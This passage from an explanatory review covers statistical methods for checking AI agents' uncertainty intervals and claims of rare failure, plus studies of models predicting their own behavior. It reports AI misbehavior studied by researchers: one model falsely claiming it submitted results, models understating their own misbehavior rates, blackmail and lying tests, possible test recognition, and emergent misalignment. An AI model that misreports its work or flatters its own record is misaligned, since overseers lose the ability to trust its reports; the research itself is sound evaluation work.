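Conformal prediction corrects intervals by adding a safety margin based on past errors. For each of n earlier questions, the evaluator measures how far the true value lay outside the interval, using a negative number if it lay inside. The evaluator sorts these distances from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the target coverage. Every new interval is then extended by that amount at both ends. With 20 earlier intervals and a 95% target, the position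 is the 20th, so the margin is the largest of the 20 distances. In FermiEval, this method brought coverage close to the target at every level, and GPT-4o-mini's average interval score at the 99% level fell from 238 to 109.

The method guarantees the target coverage, on average, only if the new cases resemble the old ones. An engineer could use it to correct an agent's estimates of how long its jobs will take, but a margin learned from short jobs could be much too small for long ones.

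*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested larger models on 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, such as the size of the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. Eleven models, since superseded, could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% interval. None reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance can't explain shortfalls this large.

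The models gave wider intervals when their estimates were worse, but not by enough. Most had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was over 100,000. Coverage also fell when Qin and Andriushchenko asked for an interval without specifying 90%, from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%.

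### Measuring a material with a flawed simulator

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) had agents do the measuring themselves, whereas the models in those two studies estimated facts that others had established. An agent at a simulated laboratory bench receives data from one experiment in which a plate of unknown material is heated on one side. It can design four more experiments, and it has a simulator of heat flow to fit to the results. It then reports how well the plate conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how quickly it loses heat to the air, each with a 95% interval. The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so the true values are known exactly.

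The tasks are difficult because the agent's simulator may be wrong. In 38 of the 93 tasks it left out something real, such as a glued joint inside the plate, heat radiating from the front, heat escaping through the sides, or a conductivity that changes with temperature. The agent had no correct simulator to switch to. Other tasks had weak data or a simulator whose grid was too coarse, and about 30% were controls with nothing wrong. Nine models attempted every task three times.

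The table gives results for the 38 tasks with missing physics. The interval scores use base-10 logarithms, and the error and half-width are medians, expressed as percentages of the value. All columns except the last show results for default settings.

| Model | Coverage | Interval score | Error of estimate | Half-width of interval | Coverage at highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
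| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 0.037 | 0.2% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0.77 | 17% | 8% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0.75 | 17% | 5% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 1.35 | 19% | 6% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 1.39 | 17% | 3% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 1.43 | 18% | 3% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 2.07 | 20% | 1% | 21% |
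| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 1.76 | 17% | 1% | 17% |

The two best models gave narrower intervals than Opus, and their estimates were far closer to the truth. In one practice task, the true conductivity was 0.70 and rose with temperature, but the simulator left out that rise. Opus heated the plate strongly in every experiment, estimated 1.2 and gave a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, where the simulator's error had little effect, and gave a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus's interval score was 2.66 and Astra's was 0.025.

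Across all tasks with missing physics, Astra ran a low-power experiment in 70% of attempts and Opus in 8%. In 96% of attempts, Astra also based its estimates on a single set of data that the simulator fitted well, while Opus often combined data that the simulator couldn't fit. Recognizing the problem helped, but Opus's coverage was still only 77% when it correctly named the missing effect. Astra's coverage was 82% even when it did not name the effect.

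Pooling all the tasks would have hidden much of this. Opus had 100% coverage on the controls and on tasks where it had to choose the one correct simulator from several. When none of the simulators was correct, its coverage fell to 30%, although there were only three such tasks. Good coverage for one quantity also did not guarantee good coverage for another. The agents had to predict a further measurement that they could not run. On the tasks with missing physics, Opus's intervals for that prediction always contained the true value.

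Weston and colleagues then added hints to the prompts of the three Claude 5.5 models. In one hint, they explained that the fitting tool's ranges assume a correct simulator, and told the agent to widen them to allow for the simulator's error. Coverage changed by at most one percentage point for each model. A hint about general scientific practice produced a small gain for Opus only.

A third hint described Astra's strategy of finding conditions in which the simulator is accurate. Interval scores improved by a factor of 2.5 for Opus, 1.6 for Sonnet and 1.8 for Haiku. A repeat on new tasks gave similar results. Coverage rose by only 4, 0 and 7 points, because the intervals shrank along with the errors. An evaluator who looked only at coverage would have concluded that the hint had almost no effect.

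More reasoning had a much larger effect on these three models. At its second-highest setting, Opus reached 97% coverage and its interval score improved 28-fold. However, it wrote about 47,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, up from 3,500 by default. Its scores on the controls also improved, so it was not simply widening every interval. Length alone does not explain the gain, since Qwen wrote about 70,000 tokens per attempt by default and had 38% coverage. The older Sonnet and the other two open-weight models gained little or nothing from their highest settings.

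Coverage for Opus was slightly lower at its highest setting (93%) because some attempts reached a limit on input length and never submitted an answer. Weston and colleagues counted these attempts as misses. Across all tasks at that setting, 33 of 198 attempts ended this way, and in 16 of those 33, Opus reported that it had submitted its results.

### Intervals about the agent's own behavior

The intervals in SciResearch-Eval show how well an agent can estimate the error in its own measurements, but they don't cover its conduct. An agent could give perfectly calibrated intervals for a plate's conductivity and still be unable to estimate how often it deletes files without approval. One model falsely reported submissions, though the intervals it did submit were nearly always right.

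A few studies have asked agents about their own resource use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) had coding agents predict, before starting a task, how many tokens it would take. The predictions correlated only modestly with actual use and were consistently too low. *TokenCast* (2026) also collects token estimates, both at the start of a task and at later points. *BAGEN* (2026) comes closest to the kind of claim discussed here. Partway through a task, an agent states whether it can finish within its token budget and, if so, gives a lower and an upper limit for the tokens it still needs. Token use is convenient to test because the software records it exactly. But BAGEN's prompt specifies only the tightest interval that still contains the true number, without a confidence level, so there is no target share of misses and no value of α to use in the interval score.

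No published study appears to have tested the intervals that models state for how often they break rules or fail. Such intervals would probably often miss the true rate. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the rates that models stated directly averaged far below the measured rates, so a narrow interval around a typical stated rate would leave out the true one.

A basic test would be fairly easy to run. An evaluator could choose 20 unrelated rules, ask the agent for a 95% interval on the number of times it would violate each rule in 200 sessions, and then run the 4,000 sessions. Five or more misses would refute the stated confidence. If the agent passed, the interval scores would show whether its ranges were narrow enough to be useful.

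## Checking claims that a failure is rare

Suppose a coding agent claims that it deletes a customer's data in at most 1 session in 1,000. This is a safety bound, a claim that a harmful event happens no more often than a stated rate. The claim is correct if the true rate is at or below that number, so the evaluator only has to find out whether it is higher.

### How many clean sessions the claim needs

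If the agent's true rate is p, the chance of seeing no deletions in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, an evaluator with a clean record rules out any rate that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper limit, which solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n, a result called the "rule of three." A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 clean sessions, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact numbers, 2,995 and 29,956.

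The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's failure rate is below the limit.

A single deletion in 2,995 sessions doesn't prove that the claim is false, because agents that are safer than claimed often have at least one. An agent that deletes data in 1 session in 2,000, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing all 2,995 sessions without a deletion. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

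Most public safety tests are much too small to check claims like this. Kaur examined eight sets of test questions, the largest with 2,100. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. A result of no harmful answers there puts an upper limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the failure rate, and Kaur recommends publishing that limit instead of only reporting that no harm occurred. For a claimed rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets are that large.

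### When some sessions fail

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) limit extends the same reasoning to records with failures. After k failures, it is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures would be 5%.

| Deletions | Upper limit after 3,000 sessions | Sessions needed to support "at most 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
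| 3 | 0.26% | 7,800 |

To refute the claim, the evaluator needs more deletions than a rate of 1 in 1,000 could plausibly produce. An upper limit above 0.1% is not enough. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 3,000 sessions would contain seven or more deletions only about 3% of the time, so seven would count against the claim. One to six deletions would leave the claim undecided.

The Wilson limit is an approximation that needs no special software:

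upper limit = [k + z²/2 + z√(k(1 − k/n) + z²/4)] / (n + z²),

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% limit. Three deletions in 3,000 sessions give 0.25%, close to the exact 0.26%. With no deletions the formula reduces to about 2.7/n, so it would accept the claim after roughly 2,700 clean sessions. An agent with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 6.7% chance of achieving that, which is slightly more than the intended 5%. The exact method never exceeds 5%, although Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, notes that it is conservative. For a safety claim, that is probably the better way to err.

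The interval in most textbooks, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unusable here. When there are no failures its width is zero, so a single session without a failure would seem to prove perfect safety. This interval was among the least accurate in Anglin's simulations. Published upper limits also often come from two-sided 95% intervals, which allow only a 2.5% error at the upper end. After n sessions with no failures, the exact version of that limit is about 3.7/n.

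### Why average scores say little

Suppose the agent states a rate of 0.001 and the truth is 0.01. The expected Brier score rises by only (0.001 − 0.01)², or about 0.00008 per session, and the expected log score rises by

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014.

Both scores can easily miss this tenfold error, because the agent has a 37% chance of completing 100 sessions without a failure. In that case, the false claim scores better than the true rate under both rules.

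When an agent states the same rate for every session, both scores depend only on the number of failures, so it is easier to compare that number with the claim directly. Both scores also treat a bound as a best guess. If an agent claims at most 1 failure in 1,000 sessions and its true rate is 1 in 100,000, the claim is correct, but the agent would have earned a better expected score by stating the lower rate.

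The quantile score is designed for bounds, and is useful when an agent states one for each of many situations. For each rule, say, the agent gives a rate u that it is 95% sure its true rate x does not exceed. The penalty is

- u − x if the bound holds;
- 19 × (x − u) if it does not.

As with the interval score, the agent does best by stating the bound it believes, because raising u improves its expected score only while the chance that the rate is above u exceeds 1 in 20. At 99% confidence, the factor is 99 instead of 19.

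If the true rate is 3 violations per 1,000 sessions, a bound of 1 scores 38, a bound of 5 scores 2, and a bound of 50 scores 47. The evaluator rarely knows this rate exactly, but can instead ask for a bound on the number of violations in a fixed set of sessions, as with two-sided intervals.

### Looking at the results early

The limits so far assume that the evaluator fixed the number of sessions in advance. Suppose an evaluator plans 2,995 sessions, sees a deletion, and extends the test to 4,700, then to 6,300 after a second deletion and 7,800 after a third. Each limit in the table is valid on its own, but the agent now has four chances to pass. If its true deletion rate is 1 in 1,000, its total chance of passing is about 11% instead of 5%.

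*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) measured a similar effect in 10,000 simulated comparisons of equal systems. Checking an ordinary 95% interval after every batch, and stopping as soon as it showed a difference in one direction, gave a false result in 16.4% of them. A single check planned in advance would have given one in 2.5%.

An anytime-valid limit holds at every sample size at once, so the evaluator can stop whenever they like, but it is higher than an ordinary limit. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studied automatic checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work, and its anytime-valid limits were about three times as high as ordinary ones from the same data. The 95% upper limit on how often the checks accepted faulty work rose from 6.6% to 19.2%, and the limit on how often they rejected good work rose from 7.4% to 21.4%. The method was also more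 cautious than it had to be, since its nominal 95% limits held in every simulation that tested them against the average rate they were meant to cover.

The testing burden can be much smaller when the evaluator is checking one particular claim. To test the claim of 1 in 1,000, the evaluator can keep a running number that starts at 1. Every clean session multiplies it by 0.9998/0.999, and every deletion multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001, or one-fifth. The evaluator accepts the claim if the number ever reaches 20. If the agent's true rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, the expected value of this number never exceeds 1, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

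An agent with no deletions passes this test after about 3,740 sessions, a quarter more than the fixed plan needs, and each deletion adds about 2,000 sessions. The 0.0002 is the rate the evaluator expects of a good agent. The evaluator must choose it before the test, and a poor choice makes the test longer but does not invalidate it.

### When the sessions are a poor guide to deployment

A clean record puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of sessions the evaluator ran. An agent might delete data only when a disk is nearly full, and a test on machines with empty disks would miss this. Kaur points out that if such situations are rare in testing and common in deployment, the test places no upper limit on the rate in deployment. The same problem arises if the agent behaves better because it recognizes the test. A judge that misses some deletions also weakens the limit.

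Bhardwaj and colleagues showed that a clean record can be misleading. They damaged correct pieces of work in various ways to test their automatic checks, and repaired the checks that missed the damage. The repaired checks then caught all 171 faulty versions in the main set, which put the upper limit on their miss rate at 2.2%. But the damage in that set was crude, such as emptying a whole file. When the researchers tried a new kind of damage, such as keeping a document's headings but removing the text under them, the unchanged checks accepted 14 of 60 faulty versions, or 23%. The earlier result had mainly shown that the checks could catch the faults used to repair them.

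Sessions that resemble each other also carry less information than their number suggests. If an evaluator writes sessions in groups of m similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, then n sessions are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 3,000 sessions in groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The record is worth about 880 independent sessions, and the limit after a clean test rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends modeling the groups directly for a published limit.

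The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt. The report supports a rate of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt, but the rate per answer, which matters more to users, can't be recovered. Steps within a session are an even worse unit. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, and that different parts of a system can fail together because they run on the same model.

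In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined what happens when one failure can make the next more or less likely. Assuming that test results were independent was sometimes harmless and sometimes far too optimistic. In some cases, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few. One plausible reason is that scattered failures are evidence against clustering, while a record with no failures leaves clustering possible.

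A low failure rate gives less protection against attackers, because they look for failures. If a request produces harm 1 time in 1,000, an attacker who can make 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed. A bound on the failure rate under attack therefore needs to specify how many attempts attackers get and what methods they can use.

Testing with skilled attackers is more informative than sending random prompts, but it yields fewer trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial. In Kaur's example, such an expert breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the expert fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 equally well. If the expert could also break 85% of safe models, a failed attack would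 raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Estimating these percentages requires trying the same attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

### Harm that takes several steps

Some harmful tasks, such as an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure, take many steps. Complete successes are rare, so evaluators often divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one from a prepared state. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what evaluators can conclude from a record of failures at every milestone when the agent can make many attempts in deployment.

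The answer depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose there are k milestones with success probabilities p₁ to p_k, and the agent can make B attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has to pass all the milestones in an unbroken run. There are B − k + 1 places where that run could fall, so

chance of completing the task ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k.

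If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the successes can fall on any k of the B attempts, so the multiplier is the number of ways to choose k attempts from B. With 4 milestones and 10 attempts, the multiplier is 210, compared with 7 when a failure erases all progress. The general result also covers tasks whose checkpoints save progress only at some milestones.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a published test in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. From such a record, we can infer with 97.5% confidence that the product of the four success probabilities is at most about 0.00006. If failures erase all progress, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted calculation extends that to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

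They also worked out how many failed tries an evaluator needs in order to certify a low risk. For a rare outcome with confidence 1 − α and target risk ε, the minimum is approximately

- ln(1/α) × (B/ε)^(1/k) if failures erase all progress;
- ln(1/α) × B / (k! × ε)^(1/k) if the agent keeps its progress.

With four milestones, a million attempts and a target risk of 1 in 10,000, the certificates in the study need about 1,200 failed tries in the first case and 16 million in the second. The most efficient test divides almost all the tries about equally among the milestones in the parts of the task that the agent is unlikely to complete.

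These guarantees assume that the agent can't skip milestones or find another route, that every attempt uses up part of the budget, and that the agent's chance of success at each milestone is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever happened earlier. The test does not check the third assumption, which fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or if the prepared states are harder than the ones it would reach on its own.

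Multiplying milestone success rates also fails if attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose that in 1% of campaigns the agent has a leaked password that makes every step work, and in the rest no step works. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a 1% success rate. Multiplying those rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both in the same campaign, but the true chance is 1%.

### Very high reliability and prior evidence

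Some industries need failure rates far below anything discussed so far. A common requirement for passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that testing could not establish such rates for complex software. They considered an observer with no useful prior knowledge who has seen a program run for t₀ hours without failing. Under a simple model of that ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

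t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a failure-free period, the observer can therefore expect only an even chance of another one as long. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 100,000 years on one machine.

Prior knowledge helps only if it is already strong. In another of their examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. Under the example's assumptions, the observer can justify this only by having believed before the test that the chance was at least about 46%.

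Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that might fill the gap. A development method with ten successes in ten projects still leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next project fails, if nothing else is known. Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program, which may not match the real world. Combining such evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. They also discussed avoiding the need for such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reduction in risk has to come from separate safety mechanisms.

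Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument and found its main conclusion still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but there was now doubt about whether the simulation and the program judging its results could be trusted. They also explained that the limit on what can be shown depends on the system and the evidence available, rejecting a common reading of their earlier paper that no software could be shown to fail less often than some fixed rate, such as 1 in 10,000.

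Researchers have since made more progress on the use of prior evidence. Few people can honestly describe their full range of beliefs about an agent's failure rate, and an invented description can decide the result when there are no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) have the assessor state only a confidence θ that the rate is at most some low target ε. They then find the least favorable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. After n clean sessions, the lowest justifiable confidence that the rate is at most p is

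θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table applies this to the coding agent's claim of at most 1 deletion in 1,000 sessions, with a target rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean sessions needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |

Strong prior confidence can make most of the testing unnecessary, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that it could make road testing of self-driving cars feasible. But that confidence needs a basis, and Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. For the coding agent, the equivalent might be a permission system that blocks deletions. The agent's own claim would justify 90% confidence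 only if similar claims had held up before, and checking those would have taken thousands of sessions each.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the approach to assessors who can state their confidence in several ranges of failure rates. They calculate the lowest justifiable probability that a system will complete a given number of future runs without failing, and they can do this even if the system failed during testing. They warn that beliefs that are cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another, so the assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim.

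The table also assumes that sessions are independent. Salako and Zhao allowed for doubt about this and found that testing can be futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence, because further sessions without a failure eventually lower confidence in the system.

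## Comparing the claim with forecasts made without asking the system

Suppose an AI assistant predicts that it will give in to a user's objection more often on questions about law than on questions about arithmetic, and a test confirms this. The result doesn't show that the assistant has self-knowledge. If most AI assistants give in more often on law, anyone who knew that could have made the same prediction. To find out whether asking the system was worthwhile, an evaluator has to compare its claim with forecasts of the same behavior made without asking it.

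### Which forecasts to compare

| Comparison forecast | How to get it | What to suspect if it does as well as the self-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Average the system's earlier results over all situations | The claim doesn't help to tell situations apart |
| Other models' measured behavior | Run the same test on other models and average their rates in each situation | The system behaves much like the others, and measuring them would have been enough |
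| Other models' self-claims | Ask other models the same question about themselves | The claim is one that any model would make |
| Question about AI in general | Ask the same system how often "capable AI agents in general" would do this | The system is using general knowledge about AI |
| Outside analyst | Give a different model the system's name and past results, and ask it for a forecast | The useful information was in the past results |

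The comparison is fair only if each forecaster has the same information. If the system sees the exact test questions and the analyst sees only a summary, a better score for the system may only show that seeing the questions helps. The question about AI in general is the easiest fair comparison, because the evaluator only has to change the subject of the prompt.

### The skill score

The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the claims' score to the comparison forecast's score. It is 1 for perfect claims, 0 for claims that score the same as the comparison forecast, and negative for claims that score worse.

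A claim's score depends heavily on which forecast it is compared with. In an invented example, a coding agent states its chance of deleting a file without approval in four kinds of session, and the evaluator runs 50 sessions of each kind.

| Kind of session | Sessions with a deletion | Agent's claim | Average rate of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a repository | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Reorganizing code | 20% | 20% | 20% |
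| Fixing a bug | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Editing documentation | 4% | 5% | 5% |

The agent's Brier score is 0.1306. Forecasting the base rate of 18% every time would score 0.1476, so the agent's skill score against the base rate is 0.12. This is close to the best possible, since knowing all four rates exactly would give a skill score of only 0.13. But forecasting with the other models' rates would score 0.1288, and the agent's skill score against those forecasts is −0.01. An evaluator who already had those rates would have gained little by asking the agent.

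### The noise ceiling

Correlations between predicted and measured rates also have an upper limit, because the measured rates contain chance errors. This limit, called the noise ceiling, is the correlation a perfect forecaster would reach. It equals the square root of the reliability, the share of the variation in measured rates that comes from real differences between situations.

Suppose an agent's true violation rates average 30% over many situations, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the evaluator measures each rate on 20 questions. Chance adds about as much variation as the real differences do, so the reliability of the measured rates is about 0.5. Even a perfect forecast of the true rates would then have an expected correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured rates, and a forecaster with a correlation of 0.6 would be doing very well. With 200 questions per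 situation, this ceiling would be about 0.95. An evaluator who doesn't estimate the ceiling can't tell whether a low correlation means that the forecaster knew little or that the test was too small.

### "Strangers to Themselves"

Blandfort and Pawar made these comparisons in September 2026, on their nine tests of behavior:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole;
- using a forbidden tool under growing pressure;
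- answering exam questions correctly;
- abandoning a correct answer when a user disagrees;
- picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points;
- breaking an airline's booking policy;
- handing an airline customer over to a human;
- lying under pressure about something the model believes;
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die when the model's goals are under threat.

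The twelve models include six small or medium-sized ones, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last three are each counted twice, with and without reasoning. For each model and test, the correlations cover the 7 to 33 situations in the held-out test set. A constant forecast, such as the base rate, counts as a correlation of zero.

The analysis excludes 15 of the 108 combinations of model and test. In nine of these, the model never misbehaved, so there was no order of situations to predict. In the other six, the reliability was below 0.5. The table gives the average correlation for all 15 prediction methods.

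| Information available | Who or what makes the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| | Other models, about themselves | 0.10 |
| | The model, on which of two values it would put first | 0.09 |
| | The model, choosing the riskier of two situations | 0.22 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
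| | An outside analyst, given the rates as examples | 0.28 |
| | An outside analyst, given the rates as one block of text | 0.30 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
| | The model, choosing the riskier of two situations | 0.22 |
| New scenarios based on the description | The model's measured behavior in them | 0.14 |
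| New scenarios based on the exact items | The model's measured behavior in them | 0.11 |
| The same test, run on other models | Their average measured behavior | 0.53 |

More information improved the models' predictions about themselves, but it also improved the other predictions. When models saw the exact items, they predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general (0.24 against 0.28, a small difference that could easily be due to chance). The typical self-prediction with the exact items reached 27% of the noise ceiling.

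The 0.35 for other models' self-claims is probably partly due to averaging, since the mean of several models' answers is less noisy than one model's answers. In a comparison without that advantage, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against its own behavior and then against the behavior of each other model. The average correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, so a model's answers about itself matched the other models' behavior almost as well as its own behavior.

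The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, made better use of a model's past results than the model did, but this may only be because it was a better forecaster. To check this, the researchers gave six models each other's results as well as their own. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model had its own results and 0.25 when it had another's.

The 0.53 for other models' behavior is not a standard that self-claims have to meet, because it uses results from the very situations in question. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling, then

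model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)².

On the exam questions, this share was only about 4%. Models tend to do badly on the same subjects, so failing to beat the other models there would be little evidence about self-knowledge. On the airline policy test, the share was about 97%, so self-knowledge could have helped a lot. Yet the models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of only 0.01 when based on a description and 0.11 when based on the exact opening of each conversation. These correlations are weaker evidence than the size of the share suggests, because they rest on only seven situations per model and single-case predictions are limited in long tasks.

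The study did find some sign of model-specific knowledge. After allowing for what other models' behavior predicted, self-predictions made from the exact items had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's behavior (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from the tests of demographic bias and of giving in to users. It could reflect self-knowledge, or a general understanding of the questions that the other models in this group happened to lack. Direct self-claims made from a description added nothing detectable.

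### The flattering shift

Asking a model about itself did change the level of its answers. On the six tests where a high rate means misbehavior, models' estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On the exam questions, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were 7 points higher from a description, which rules out a general tendency to give lower numbers about oneself. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

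Asking about AI in general removed most of the understatement but did not make the typical answer more accurate. With only a description, the average error was 27 points for AI in general and 25 for the model itself. With the exact items, it was 24 and 23. On the test that offered points for wrong answers, the answers about AI in general were 31 points above the measured rates, while those about the model itself were 2 points below. An evaluator can ask about AI in general to avoid a predictable bias, but shouldn't treat the answer as a corrected estimate.

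### Larger models and other limits

Larger models did not give detectably better accounts of themselves. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation for their direct self-claims was 0.02 higher than for those of the smaller models (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible. Over all twelve entries, models that answered more exam questions correctly tended to predict themselves better from a description, but this could be chance (p ≈ 0.12). The study doesn't cover the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released.

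Reasoning improved predictions with the exact items for two of the three large models. Their predictions about AI in general also improved, which suggests they had become better at reading the questions.

Some gaps in the data are hard to avoid. The best-behaved models dropped out of several tests because they never misbehaved, and some may have recognized the test. The study also can't fully separate a model that doesn't know its own tendencies from one that hides them. The researchers tried a survey technique for sensitive topics, in which the model says only how many items on a list apply to it, not which ones. This produced no useful predictions, but it doesn't rule out concealment.

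Measuring a model's behavior in similar scenarios was not a reliable substitute for asking it. This method worked best on the blackmail and leaking test, with a correlation of 0.56. When the scenario writer also saw the original prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27, because the new scenarios copied the format (an email inbox) but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

### Predicting a single answer

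Other researchers have looked for privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use and an outside observer can't. They usually train two models on the same record of how one of them behaves, then check whether that model predicts its own behavior better than the other model does.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found in *Looking Inward* that models had an advantage over other models in predicting simple features of their own short answers. In one comparison, a model predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while a second model trained on the same record of that behavior was correct 31.8% of the time. When the researchers changed the first model's behavior with further training, its predictions changed to match. The advantage did not extend to sycophancy or to long answers.

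*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model may predict itself better than another model simply because the two differ in training data or design. Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. The model trained on the other's record did as well as the model trained on its own record. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes, from a benchmark built to test this, that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, although their performance doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks.

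Even if models have this access, it may not help with the claims an evaluator most wants to check. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model could learn to report a feature of one answer because that feature is present in the computation that produces the answer. No single computation contains a rate over many situations, so a model might be able to predict the second word of its next reply but be unable to predict how often it breaks a rule.

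### Models trained to be harmful

The strongest evidence that models' claims about themselves can be informative comes from models whose behavior researchers changed on purpose. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to write insecure code could then state, "The code I write is insecure."

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether such models' descriptions of themselves reflect this change. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then realigned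 the models by training them on correct answers or secure code.

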